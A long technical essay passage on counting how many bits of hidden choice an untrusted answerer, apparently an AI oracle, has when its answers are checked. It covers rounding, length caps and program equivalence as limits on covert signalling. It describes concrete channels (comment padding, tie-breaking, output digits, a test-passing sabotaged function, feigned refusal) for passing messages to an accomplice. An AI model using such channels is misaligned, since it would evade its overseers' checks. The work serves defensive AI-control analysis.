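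Constraints other than simple sums can also have this effect. *Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables* (Koliander, Pichler and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a random point on a circle of radius 1. Both coordinates vary continuously, but they must satisfy x² + y² = 1, so the point has only one dimension. Its ordinary two-dimensional differential entropy isn't defined.

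Information dimension is a property of a probability distribution, so it describes what an answerer tends to do. Csiszár reports Rényi's result that the dimension of a mixture of a discrete part and a continuous part equals the weight of the continuous part. Suppose an answerer gives exactly 12 mm half of the time and otherwise picks uniformly from the whole interval. The dimension is then 1/2, and each extra decimal place adds 1.66 bits of entropy but still adds 3.32 bits to the capacity, which sets the safety limit.

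### Counting without cells

Rounding cells sometimes separate answers that are almost identical. A designer could instead treat two thicknesses as the same answer whenever they lie within some distance ε of each other, but, as the opening section showed, this isn't an equivalence relation. Extending the rule until it becomes one puts every thickness in a single class, so the count falls to 0 bits. With ε = 0.05 mm, for example, 10.00 mm is equivalent to 10.04 mm, which is equivalent to 10.08 mm, and 249 such steps lead from 10.00 mm to 19.96 mm.

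The standard alternative drops classes altogether and counts points. It goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov, who developed it with Vladimir Tikhomirov in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959). There are two numbers:

- The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of valid answers such that every valid answer lies within ε of at least one of them.
- The packing number M(ε) is the largest number of valid answers that all lie more than ε apart.

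The smallest covering gives the number of standard forms a designer needs to replace every answer with an error of at most ε. The largest packing gives the number of answers a recipient can tell apart. If each reading of an answer may be off by up to ε in either direction, two answers more than 2ε apart can never produce the same reading. The answerer can therefore send log₂ M(2ε) bits without confusion.

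The two numbers are closely related:

M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

*Fundamental limitations for measurements in quantum many-body systems* (2018) includes a short proof. For the left side, if the packing had more answers than the covering has points, two of the packed answers would lie within ε of the same point. They would then be within 2ε of each other, but packed answers must be more than 2ε apart. For the right side, the proof starts with a largest possible packing with distance ε. Any valid answer more than ε away from all its members could be added to make it larger, which is impossible. Every valid answer is therefore within ε of some member, so the packing is also a covering.

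For one plate thickness and ε = 0.05 mm, the smallest covering has 100 points (10.05, 10.15 and so on up to 19.95). The packing numbers are M(0.1) = 100 and M(0.05) = 200, so the inequality is 100 ≤ 100 ≤ 200, or 6.64, 6.64 and 7.64 bits. Ordinary rounding into cells 0.1 mm wide also gives 100, so here it matches the smallest covering. For all three plates, with distance defined as the largest difference in any one thickness, the bit counts triple to 19.9, 19.9 and 22.9.

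Published figures need some care because conventions differ. De Micheli and Viano (2016), in *Fredholm integral equations of the first kind and topological information theory*, follow Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov in calling log₂ M(ε) the ε-capacity, with M(ε) as above. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics instead counts non-overlapping balls of radius ε, whose centres must be more than 2ε apart. For one thickness and ε = 0.05 mm, this gives a count of about 100 instead of 200, a difference of one bit.

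Covering numbers also give a set its own growth rate, without any probability distribution. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) states that, for a ball in d dimensions, log N(ε) grows like d × log(1/ε). Covering numbers can also handle answers with infinitely many dimensions. Suppose the engineer lets the thickness vary along the beam, so that the answer is a curve built from infinitely many waves. De Micheli and Viano study sets of this kind, in which the permitted size of each successive component shrinks towards zero. In their lower bound on log₂ N(ε), each component with a permitted size λ larger than ε contributes log₂(λ/ε) bits, and smaller components contribute nothing.

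If the permitted sizes are 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 mm, and keep halving, then at ε = 0.1 mm the bound is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10 bits. At 0.05 mm it is 15 bits, and at 0.025 mm it is 21. The bound is finite at every ε, but each halving of ε adds more bits than the one before, so no finite dimension describes the growth.

### Trouble at the cell edges

With cells 0.1 mm wide, thicknesses of 10.0999 and 10.1001 mm fall in different cells, although they differ by only 0.0002 mm, while 10.1001 and 10.1999 mm fall in the same cell. The count is still valid, provided that the recipient gets only the rounded value, but for a small valid set it depends on where the cell edges fall. If the checker accepts thicknesses from 15.00 up to 15.10 mm, there is one cell and the answerer has no discretion. If it accepts 14.95 up to 15.05 mm, an interval of the same width, the interval crosses an edge and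 the answerer has one bit. With three thicknesses, a valid region no larger than a single cell can overlap 2³ = 8 cells, which is 3 bits.

The effect doesn't always fade as the cells shrink. Suppose two plates must have equal thickness, and software rounds both thicknesses down to multiples of 0.1 mm, giving 100 possible pairs of outputs. If it instead rounds the second thickness to the nearest multiple, the second set of cell edges shifts by half a cell, so the pair changes every 0.05 mm. That gives 200 possible pairs, or one more bit, and the extra bit remains at every finer resolution. Koliander and colleagues note that, for constrained random variables in general, shifting the grid can change the entropy of the rounded values, even after the correction for dimension.

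Two records of a single thickness can leak the extra bit in the same way. If the workshop receives the thickness rounded down to a multiple of 0.1 mm and an archive stores it rounded to the nearest 0.1 mm, someone who sees both can distinguish 200 cases.

Rounding can also turn a valid answer into an invalid one, as happened with 1.41 in the previous section. A thickness of 19.97 mm rounded to the nearest 0.1 mm becomes 20.0 mm, which the checker rejects. Rounding down avoids that failure but not others. Suppose the total must be at least 45 mm and the answerer proposes 15.04, 15.04 and 14.93, which add up to 45.01. Both methods give 15.0, 15.0 and 14.9, which add up to 44.9, so the beam is too thin.

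The safest order is therefore to round first and check afterwards. The order also changes the count. When the total must be exactly 45 mm, checking first and then rounding down to the nearest 0.1 mm leaves 22,498 possible outputs, or 14.46 bits. Only 7,498 of those still add up to 45 mm, which gives the 12.87 bits in the earlier table. The rest add up to 44.9 or 44.8 mm.

Rounding first can leave no valid answers. If the total had to be exactly 45.05 mm, no three thicknesses in multiples of 0.1 mm would add up to it, although infinitely many real-valued designs would. The designer would then have to loosen the requirement, use a finer grid, or let the answerer choose two thicknesses and have the software calculate the third.

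### Choosing the resolution

Nothing in the mathematics fixes δ. Designers usually have one of four grounds for choosing it, and these support quite different claims.

The checker's tolerance can determine how finely to divide the possible answers. Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, consider checkers that accept any answer close enough to the best one. They divide the possible answers into cubes of side ε and show how to choose ε from the loss the user will tolerate. If the value of an answer changes by at most k for each unit of distance, ε should be the tolerated loss divided by k. For example, if changing all three thicknesses by 1 mm changes the beam's weight by at most 20 kg, and the checker tolerates 1 kg of excess weight, then ε = 1/20 = 0.05 mm.

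This grid is sensible for searching, but its size doesn't measure the answerer's discretion. Alpcan and colleagues use the logarithm of the number of cubes to measure how much someone learns from the solution's location. In their example, the task is to maximise 3x² + x for x between −1 and 1, with ε = 0.001. Learning which of the 2,000 cells contains the solution gives 10.97 bits, but the answerer has almost no choice, because only answers within about 0.001 of x = 1 qualify.

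A tolerance can also make the count too low. Suppose the ideal thickness is 15 mm and the checker accepts anything from 14.5 up to 15.5 mm. A designer who treats the 1 mm tolerance as the resolution might count one cell and report 0 bits. But that interval contains 2⁴⁹ double-precision numbers, so an unrounded answer carries 49 bits. A wider tolerance gives the answerer more freedom unless the software rounds answers to match.

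Manufacturing and measurement precision limit what someone can learn from the finished beam. If a plate's actual thickness may differ from the drawing by up to 0.05 mm, the packing argument gives 100 designs per plate that can always be told apart, or 19.9 bits for the beam. A better measuring instrument doesn't raise this limit, because the error is made in the workshop. The limit applies only to people who see the beam but not the design file, which contains every digit the answerer wrote.

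The effect on the decision is the best guide to how much accuracy the engineer can give up. If differences below 0.1 mm change neither the order nor the safety margin, rounding to 0.1 mm does no harm and removes 136 of the 156 bits. This reasoning fails where a decision has a threshold. Suppose the buyer uses a different supplier for plates of 15 mm or more. Then 14.9999 mm and 15.0001 mm lead to different orders, and however small δ is, two values within δ of each other can still do so. The designer can place a cell edge at exactly 15 mm so that each cell leads to one order, but the count still has to include the choice of supplier.

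The remaining ground is noise, meaning random disturbance between the answerer and the recipient. Noise limits capacity without any rounding, because extra digits disappear in it. Shannon's formula covers a channel with a bandwidth of W cycles per second, a signal of average power P and Gaussian noise of power N:

C = W log₂((P + N)/N) bits per second.

A signal of that bandwidth lasting T seconds amounts to 2TW separate numbers, so dividing the total of T × C bits by 2TW gives the capacity per number:

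½ log₂(1 + P/N).

For the beam, P is the average squared distance of the thickness from 15 mm, and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose the recipient's readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, so N = 0.01. Every thickness is within 5 mm of 15 mm, the middle of the interval, so P is at most 25. The formula limits each thickness to ½ log₂ 2,501 = 5.64 bits, and the whole beam to 16.9 bits.

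That limit is somewhat too high, because the formula assumes a signal that can occasionally stray far from its average, and the thicknesses cannot leave their interval. Shannon also treats signals with a fixed maximum. When the noise is weak, the best choice is nearly uniform across the interval, and the capacity is close to the differential entropy of the signal minus that of the noise:

log₂ 10 − log₂(0.1 × √(2πe)) = 4.60 bits per thickness.

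This gives 13.8 bits for the beam. The units cancel in the subtraction, so the result is in bits even though neither term is. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm limits capacity about as much as rounding to the nearest 0.41 mm.

Relying on noise is riskier than rounding. Shannon's capacity is a rate for long messages with rare errors, so it doesn't rule out a lucky reading of a single beam. The noise also has to be fresh and beyond the answerer's control. If the workshop builds 100 beams from the same drawing with independent errors, averaging the readings cuts the standard deviation from 0.1 mm to 0.01 mm and raises the capacity from 4.60 to 7.92 bits per thickness. A digital file normally arrives without noise, so its recipient gets all 156 bits unless the software rounds the thicknesses before sending them.

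## Answers of unbounded length: caps and length weights

Programs and proofs consist of separate symbols, so they have no endless decimals to round off. Their valid sets are infinite because of padding, which is extra material that doesn't make an answer wrong. Padding can be a comment, as in the opening section, a function that nothing calls, or an idle step in a proof, such as showing that 1 + 1 = 2 when no later step uses it. If each idle step proves either 1 + 1 = 2 or 2 + 2 = 4, each one carries a bit.

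AI systems also pad proofs without any hidden purpose. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) studies proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Many AI provers train on a reward that depends only on correctness, so nothing discourages redundant steps. One, Seed-Prover, solved the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a proof of 4,357 lines, which has 16 times as many characters as the informal version. On one set of AI-written proofs, a simple program that deletes steps with no effect cut the average length from 334 tokens (words and symbols) to 302. A language model that rewrites proofs then cut it to 75. Most of the excess therefore came from steps that had some effect but weren't needed in a shorter proof.

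### Setting a length cap

The simplest remedy is a length cap, the greatest length an answer may have. There is one binary string of length 0, there are two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, so the number of strings with at most n bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

If answers can be at most n bits long, the answerer has less than n + 1 bits of discretion, whatever the question and the checker. Armstrong and O'Rorke cap the length of an oracle's messages in this way.

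A cap far above the shortest valid answer mostly leaves room for padding. Suppose the shortest valid program has 200 bits, the cap is 1,000 bits, and an 8-bit marker opens a comment that runs to the end of the text. The answerer can then add a comment of up to 792 bits. The 2⁷⁹³ − 1 possible comments, plus the option of no comment, give 2⁷⁹³ valid programs, or 793 bits of discretion, and all of these programs do the same thing when run. With a cap of 210 bits, the comment can have at most 2 bits, so there are 8 programs, or 3 bits of discretion.

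The cap has to apply to everything the recipient gets. Gu and colleagues measure proofs in tokens, ignore comments and line breaks, and count a long name the same as a short one. That suits their purpose, but infinitely many texts are 76 tokens long by this measure. Counting the lines of a proof has a similar weakness. Krajíček and Pudlák explain in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs* that bounding the number of symbols from the number of lines is much harder than the reverse, because a single line may contain very large expressions.

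The designer must also fix the cap before the answerer replies. Under a rule such as "at most twice the length of your first draft", the answerer could make the cap as high as it liked. Raising the cap on request is safer if the designer fixes the list of caps in advance. Suppose there are eight caps, and the designer moves to the next one whenever the answerer reports finding no answer. The answerer can then also choose the round in which it answers, which adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the capacity at the highest cap.

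No formula gives a cap that is always high enough. Calude and Staiger (2022) prove this in *Long and short proofs* for any consistent theory that includes a certain amount of arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can list. Suppose a computable function took the length of a statement and returned a length within which every provable statement of that length had a proof. A computer could then determine whether a statement was provable by checking every text up to the returned length. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can do this for every statement in such a theory. Every computable rule for setting caps therefore sets them too low for some theorems, and a designer who uses one has to accept that a question may have valid answers longer than the cap.

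### Counting the valid answers of each length

The limit of n + 1 bits counts every string, valid or not. When the rule for validity is simple enough, a designer can count the valid answers exactly.

Suppose a lift serves the ground, first and second floors, and the question asks for a list of commands that takes it from the ground floor to the second. The commands are U (up one floor), D (down one floor) and W (wait). The checker rejects any list that would drive the lift past the top or bottom. The shortest valid answer is UU, but UWU and UDUU also pass, and the answerer can add any number of waits and detours.

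A finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states, can perform this check. It reads an answer one symbol at a time, changes state according to each symbol, and accepts the answer if it finishes in an accepting state. Here the states are the three floors, plus one for lists that have already failed. A set of answers is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those answers.

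To count the valid lists, the designer tracks how many end on each floor. A list that ends on the second floor must have been on the first or second floor one command earlier, so each number in the second-floor column is the sum of two numbers in the row above.

| Commands | Lists ending on ground floor | On first floor | On second floor | Valid answers up to this length | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
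| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 3.58 bits |
| 5 | 21 | 29 | 20 | 32 | 5 bits |

Software can do the same for much larger automata. *Incremental Adaptive Attack Synthesis* (2019) describes a tool that represents the possible moves between states as a matrix and raises it to the kth power, which gives the number of accepted strings of length k. It can also count all accepted strings up to length k.

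A generating function packs all these counts into one formula. It is a power series in which the coefficient of xᵏ is the number of valid answers of length k. For the lift it is

x² + 3x³ + 8x⁴ + 20x⁵ + … = x²/(1 − 3x + x² + x³).

The denominator gives a rule for continuing the series. Each coefficient is three times the previous one, minus each of the two before that, so the next is 3 × 20 − 8 − 3 = 49. In the long run, each extra command multiplies the count by 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, so raising the cap by one command adds about 1.27 bits. With a cap of ten commands there are 2,865 valid answers, or 11.5 bits. Counting every string of up to ten commands would give 16.4 bits.

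Exact counts are not always practical. *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality* (2022) mentions a method for strings under several constraints that returns only upper and lower bounds. For safety, the upper bound is enough. When the answers are programs, the set of valid ones usually isn't regular, since no finite automaton can tell, for example, whether an arbitrary program doubles its input. The designer can still count all the programs of each length, valid or not, as *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* (2021) does for IMP, a small programming language. This count is an upper bound on the number of valid programs, and it is tighter than the number of strings because most strings are not programs.

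### Accepting only the shortest answers

The designer can instead set the cap relative to m, the length of the shortest valid answer. The checker then accepts lengths up to m + e, where e is an excess the designer fixes in advance. For the lift, m is 2 commands. An excess of 0 leaves 0 bits of discretion, an excess of 1 leaves 2 bits, and an excess of 2 leaves 3.58 bits. This rule is attractive because it allows long answers to hard questions without letting answers to easy ones accumulate padding.

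A small excess doesn't guarantee a small count, because many answers can tie for shortest. The prompt "Give any 10-bit string" has 1,024 shortest answers. Calude and Staiger break ties by taking the alphabetically first proof. With that rule and no excess, exactly one answer remains.

Some software that writes programs from a specification already works like this. *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) describes a search for a program of length 1, then length 2, and so on. The first program it finds is as short as possible because the search has already ruled out every shorter length. *Bottom-up Synthesis of Recursive Functional Programs using Angelic Execution* (2021) describes a system that also guarantees the smallest program meeting the specification. These guarantees come from the way the software searches, so if an untrusted answerer does the searching, the designer knows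 only the shortest answer it chose to report. Relying on the answerer's value of m therefore creates the same problem as letting it choose the cap.

Even honest searchers often miss the shortest answer. Gu and colleagues shorten proofs in rounds. In each round, their model proposes several shorter versions, and the software keeps the shortest valid one as the starting point for the next. After six rounds with 64 proposals each, they ran two more with 1,024 each. The proofs became significantly shorter again, so the shortest ones from round six were evidently not the shortest possible.

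Claims to have proved that a program is the shortest possible can also be wrong. The team behind AlphaDev, an AI system that searches for fast low-level code, published a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions. They reported a brute-force proof that no shorter program existed, which covered roughly 10³² programs and took more than three days. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two counterexamples, with 14 and 15 instructions. The 14-instruction program contains a loop, but the 15-instruction one has no branches, so it is a counterexample even if the team meant only programs without branches, a possibility Neri considers.

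Neri's 15-instruction program also shows that a measure of length can miss padding. The program looks up the destination of each number in a table of 24 one-byte entries, which doesn't count towards the 15 instructions. Six entries correspond to combinations of comparisons that can't occur, so the program never reads them. Neri filled them with 9s, but any values would work. The program therefore has room for 6 × 8 = 48 bits of padding, even though it is very short when measured in instructions.

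### What it costs to prove that nothing shorter exists

Showing that an answer is valid is usually much easier than showing that no shorter one is. One example is a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparators that each compare the values in two positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Trying all 2⁹ = 512 inputs made of 0s and 1s is enough to check a network for nine values. Proving that no network with 24 comparators can sort nine values requires ruling out every sequence of 24. Each comparator can act on any of 36 pairs of positions, so there are 36²⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁷ sequences.

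Researchers managed this with a program that discards a partial network when another of the same size is at least as good. According to *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* (2015), the optimisations that made the program fast enough also made it harder to trust. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) develops a checker with its own correctness proof. If the checker returns "yes" with a number k, a theorem guarantees that the smallest network has exactly k comparators.

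For mathematical proofs, the problem is to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can settle this by trying every text up to that length, but with an alphabet of 32 symbols and n = 100 there are more than 2⁵⁰⁰ of them. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann (reproduced in Buss, 2021, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*), Kurt Gödel asked how much faster a machine could be. He thought it possible that the time needed would grow only in proportion to n or n². Mathematicians could then choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

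Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proves Gödel's claim that the time can't grow more slowly than n. He also proves that the problem is NP-complete, even for the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". So a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and a fast method for solving this problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

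The difficulty affects "no" answers more than "yes" answers, because anyone who claims that a short proof exists can show it. *Proof Theory* (2017) discusses the conjecture NP ≠ co-NP, which says that no proof system for this simple logic has short proofs of every true formula. If the conjecture is right, there is in general no short certificate that a statement lacks a proof of at most n symbols. An answerer that has the shortest proof might then have no practical way to convince anyone that it is the shortest.

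Allowing some excess doesn't remove the problem. In *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, Atserias and Müller (2019) study Resolution, the proof system behind most modern software for logical satisfiability. They show how to turn any formula of a standard type into a new formula of size r. The new formula has a refutation of length close to r if the original is satisfiable, but otherwise its shortest refutation has a length of roughly 2 to the power √r. For r = 10,000, these lengths are about 10,000 and 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Deciding whether the original formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, so even a very rough estimate of the shortest length is hard to compute.

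These results concern the worst cases, and a systematic search may still work well when the shortest answer is short. An absolute cap avoids the issue because checking it only requires counting symbols, but it leaves the designer unable to verify some refusals. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (Monroe, 2023) shows that even when a sentence has no proof, it is hard to prove that it has no proof of a given length. The result assumes that no proof system for the same simple logic is optimal, where an optimal system is one whose proofs are never much longer than those of any other system. An answerer that reports "no proof fits under the cap" may therefore be choosing to refuse, so the count has to include refusal as an option.

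### Weighting answers by their length

Another approach keeps every valid answer but gives longer ones less weight. The natural weight for an answer of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ, the probability that ℓ coin tosses would produce it. But if every binary string is a possible answer, these weights add up to infinity, because the 2^ℓ strings of each length ℓ contribute a total of 1.

A prefix-free code fixes this. It is a set of codewords in which no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free code, but adding 11 would break it because 110 begins with 11. To see why this helps, imagine tossing a coin forever and writing down the results as 0s and 1s. The probability that the sequence begins with a particular codeword of length ℓ is 2^−ℓ. It can't begin with two different codewords, since the shorter one would then be the beginning of the longer. The probabilities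 therefore add up to at most 1:

Σ 2^−ℓ ≤ 1, with one term for each codeword.

This is Kraft's inequality. For the four codewords above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

A designer can make any set of binary texts prefix-free by marking where each text ends. A crude method adds a one-bit marker after every bit to show whether another follows, which doubles the length. Putting the text's length first and adding markers only to the digits of that length takes fewer bits. A 100-bit text then takes 114 bits instead of 200, because the number 100 has 7 binary digits and each needs one marker.

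Dividing each valid answer's weight by the total weight of the valid set gives a reference distribution. Suppose a question has exactly one valid answer at each length from m bits upward, perhaps because the answerer can add idle steps but can't choose their content. The total weight is

2^−m + 2^−(m+1) + 2^−(m+2) + … = 2 × 2^−m.

The answer with j extra bits has weight 2^−(m+j), so its probability is 2^−(j+1) and its surprisal is j + 1 bits. The length m has cancelled out, so it doesn't matter whether the shortest answer has 10 bits or 10 million. The average surprisal is

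1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2 bits,

although the valid set is infinite.

The average stays finite even if the answerer can choose the content of the padding. Suppose each bit of a comment adds two bits to the answer's length, one for its content and one for a marker. There are then 2ʲ valid answers with j-bit comments, each of length m + 2j. The total weight is again 2 × 2^−m, an answer with a j-bit comment has a surprisal of 2j + 1 bits, and the average is 3 bits.

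### Choosing a long answer on purpose

These averages apply to an answerer that picks at random from the reference distribution, but an answerer need not do so. In the first example, it could choose equally often among the 2²⁰ shortest valid answers. Its choice would then convey 20 bits, ten times the average, but would add up to a million bits to the answer's length. It could convey more with still longer answers, so the average of 2 bits does not limit how much an answerer can signal through length.

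Protection requires a length limit that the software enforces. If answers may have at most 1,023 extra bits, the first example has 1,024 valid answers and a capacity of 10 bits. In the comment example, the same cap permits comments of up to 511 bits, so there are 2⁵¹² − 1 valid answers and the capacity is almost 512 bits. This gap can't be predicted from the two averages, which differed by only one bit.

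A limit on the total number of extra bits can also work. Suppose the answerer faces 100 questions of the first kind and the software allows it 100 extra bits in total, divided among the answers however it likes. Under the reference distribution, every permitted series of answers has a total surprisal of at most 200 bits, which means a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰⁰. Since probabilities add up to at most 1, there are at most 2²⁰⁰ such series. The exact capacity is about 196 bits, or just under 2 bits per question. The average from the reference distribution becomes a real limit only because the software rejects answers that exceed the allowance. The answerer could still use all 100 extra bits on a single answer.

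### How the language affects length

All of these lengths depend on the language in which the answerer writes. The standard result on this concerns Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text x. Suppose K_A(x) is this length in programming language A and K_B(x) is the length in language B. If someone can write an interpreter for B, a program in language A that runs programs written in B, then putting the interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program. With an interpreter of c bits,

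K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

The constant c depends on the two languages but not on the text. (No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text, since ruling out a shorter program can mean waiting for one that never stops.)

An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a text of a billion bits, but it matters a great deal for surprisal, where the figures above were 2 and 3 bits. Even a constant of 1 bit can overturn a result. Suppose the shortest answer has 100 bits in the example with one valid answer at each length. A new code could use 0 for the answer that had 50 extra bits, and 1 followed by the old codeword for every other answer. This code is still prefix-free, and no codeword has grown by more than one bit. But the answer coded as 0 now has a weight of 1/2, while all the other valid answers together have a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Its surprisal drops from 51 bits to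 almost 0, and the surprisal of the previously shortest answer rises from 1 bit to 100.

The designer therefore has to choose the language before the answerer replies, and a surprisal figure means little unless the language is stated with it. A cap depends less on the language, which affects only which answers fit under it. The limit of n + 1 bits comes from counting strings, so it holds in every language.

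For proofs, though, that effect can be enormous. Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system of arithmetic can shorten proofs drastically. Buss explains that no computable function of a theorem's proof length in the stronger system bounds the length of its shortest proof in the weaker one. Gödel measured length in steps, and later mathematicians proved the result for length in symbols. No additive constant like c can exist here, because the stronger system's axioms aren't all available in the weaker one. A cap that leaves ample room for a theorem's proof in the stronger system can therefore exclude every valid proof of it in the weaker one.

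## Programs: when two texts are the same answer

A length cap makes the number of valid programs finite, but programs that differ only in their comments or variable names still count as separate answers. Counting equivalent programs as one answer removes these duplicates. The total then depends on what "equivalent" means, because two programs can produce the same outputs and still differ in speed, wording or both.

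### From identical text to identical test results

Suppose a user requests a Python function that doubles any whole number from 0 upward. The checker accepts a function if it gives the right outputs for 0, 1 and 10. These seven functions all pass:

- A returns x+x.
- B is A with spaces around the plus sign.
- C is A with the variable renamed from x to y.
- D returns x+x+0.
- E returns 2*x.
- F starts from 0 and adds 2 to it x times.
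- G returns x+x, except that it returns 0 for the input 1,000,003.

The table groups them under six equivalence relations, from the finest to the coarsest.

| Programs are equivalent if they have the same | Differences ignored | Who could notice them | Classes | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | Nobody | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Text after reformatting and renaming | Spacing, comments, names | Anyone who reads the code | 5 | 2.32 bits |
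| Normal form | Whatever the simplifying rules remove, here "+0" | Anyone who reads the code | 4 | 2 bits |
| Outputs, running time and memory use | Method of calculation | A programmer who reads or changes the code | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Outputs on all inputs | Speed and memory use | Anyone with a clock or a computing bill | 2 | 1 bit |
| Outputs on the test inputs | Behaviour on every other input | A user who enters an untested number | 1 | 0 bits |

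Reformatting is easy to automate. Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026), in *SCRBench*, convert each program into a tree that represents its structure, then print the tree as text, which discards comments and spacing. They applied this to 420 short Python programs and found two that duplicated others.

A program's normal form is what remains after software applies a fixed list of simplifying rules until no rule applies. The table's order holds only if those rules don't change speed or memory use. A rule that replaced F's loop with a multiplication would give F the same normal form as E, although F takes far longer on large inputs. Running times also need rounding, for the same reason the plate thicknesses did.

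G is wrong, and the checker accepts it only because the tests don't include the input on which it fails. The last row therefore shows 0 bits even though the answerer could choose between a correct program and a sabotaged one.

Researchers define program equivalence in different ways. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) calls two programs observationally equivalent if swapping one for the other inside any larger program never changes the output, but it uses a stricter relation that also compares the final values of the programs' variables. Wei (2026), in *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization*, uses a different definition for each kind of code and ignores small rounding differences in programs that run on graphics processors. That makes sense for an engineer, but an answerer could hide a message in the last digits of the outputs, so a count that ignores those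 digits is too low unless the software rounds them away.

### Counting behaviours instead of texts

When a program has only finitely many possible inputs, a designer can skip the texts and count behaviours directly. Suppose the specification permits a set S(x) of outputs for each input x. A program's behaviour consists of one choice from each of these sets, so the number of valid behaviours is the product of their sizes, and

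discretion = Σ log₂ |S(x)|, with one term for each input x.

One example task is to return the index of a largest element in an array of three elements, each 0 or 1. There are eight such arrays. With positions numbered from 1, the largest elements of the array 011 are at positions 2 and 3, so the program may return either.

| Arrays | Valid indices for each | Bits for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
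| 000, 111 | 3 | 1.58 | 3.17 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The specification permits 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 functions, or 6.17 bits, and all of this freedom comes from ties. An accomplice who runs the program on the five tied arrays can work out which function the answerer chose, so the choice can convey any single digit or upper- or lowercase letter. Running the program on only one array reveals at most 1.58 bits.

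The sum grows quickly with the number of possible inputs. Suppose each element can take m values instead of two. All three elements are equal in m arrays, which contribute log₂ 3 bits each. In 3m(m − 1)/2 arrays, exactly two elements tie for largest, because there are m(m − 1)/2 ways to choose the larger and smaller values and three positions for the smaller one. These arrays contribute 1 bit each, so

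discretion = m log₂ 3 + 3m(m − 1)/2.

With ten values this is 150.8 bits, and with 256 values it is about 98,326 bits. As m grows, the share of arrays with ties falls from five in eight to about 0.6%, but the number of such arrays rises. If the elements can be any whole numbers, the sum is infinite.

Capping program length at 1,000 bits still limits the answerer to less than 1,001 bits of discretion, however many inputs there are. Most of the permitted functions for m = 256 break ties without any pattern, and no program that short can compute them.

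A tie-breaking rule is much more effective. "Return the index of the first largest element" permits one output for each array, so the discretion is 0 bits for every m. To reject programs that break ties in any other way, the checker must run each program on every possible array, which takes eight runs for the original task and about 16.8 million for m = 256. Three 64-bit numbers can form 2¹⁹² arrays, far too many to try.

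The designer can avoid this check if users see only the program's outputs. When a valid program returns an index, a few lines of trusted code can replace it with the first index that holds the same value. All tied indices then produce the same output. This doesn't help if the recipient gets the program itself, because its text can still contain padding.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No software can take any two programs and correctly report whether they always behave the same way. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written, such as behaving the same as a given program. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

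The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose someone wants to know whether a program P stops on an input i. They can write a new program that takes a number x, runs P on i, discards the result and returns 2x. If P stops, the new program doubles its input, just as A does; otherwise it never returns anything. Software that could always determine whether the new program is equivalent to A could therefore determine whether any given program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

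The problem remains even in a language where every program eventually stops. For example, a program can take x as input, run P on i for x steps, and return 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't. This program always stops, but it is equivalent to "always return 0" only if P never finishes on i.

Rice's theorem also rules out an algorithm that converts every program into a standard form shared by exactly those programs with the same behaviour. With such an algorithm, we could decide whether any two programs are equivalent by comparing their standard forms. Enforced merging by behaviour is therefore impossible for a general programming language.

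The theorem still allows a person or a computer to prove that two particular programs are equivalent. An algorithm can also decide equivalence for a restricted set of programs, such as those that always stop and have finitely many inputs. Software can handle any pair of programs if it is allowed to return "don't know" for some pairs. A designer can count those pairs as different, and the total is still an upper bound on the number of distinct answers.

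### Standard forms for small input domains

For a finite domain, the simplest standard form is a table of every input with its output. Two programs have the same behaviour exactly when their tables match. But a program with n yes-or-no inputs needs a table with 2ⁿ rows, which is impractical for large n.

A binary decision diagram stores the same information more compactly, as a series of questions about one input at a time. For the first largest element of an array of three zeros and ones, the questions are:

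1. Is the first element 1? If so, return 1.
2. If not, is the second element 1? If so, return 2.
3. If not, is the third element 1? If so, return 3. Otherwise return 1.

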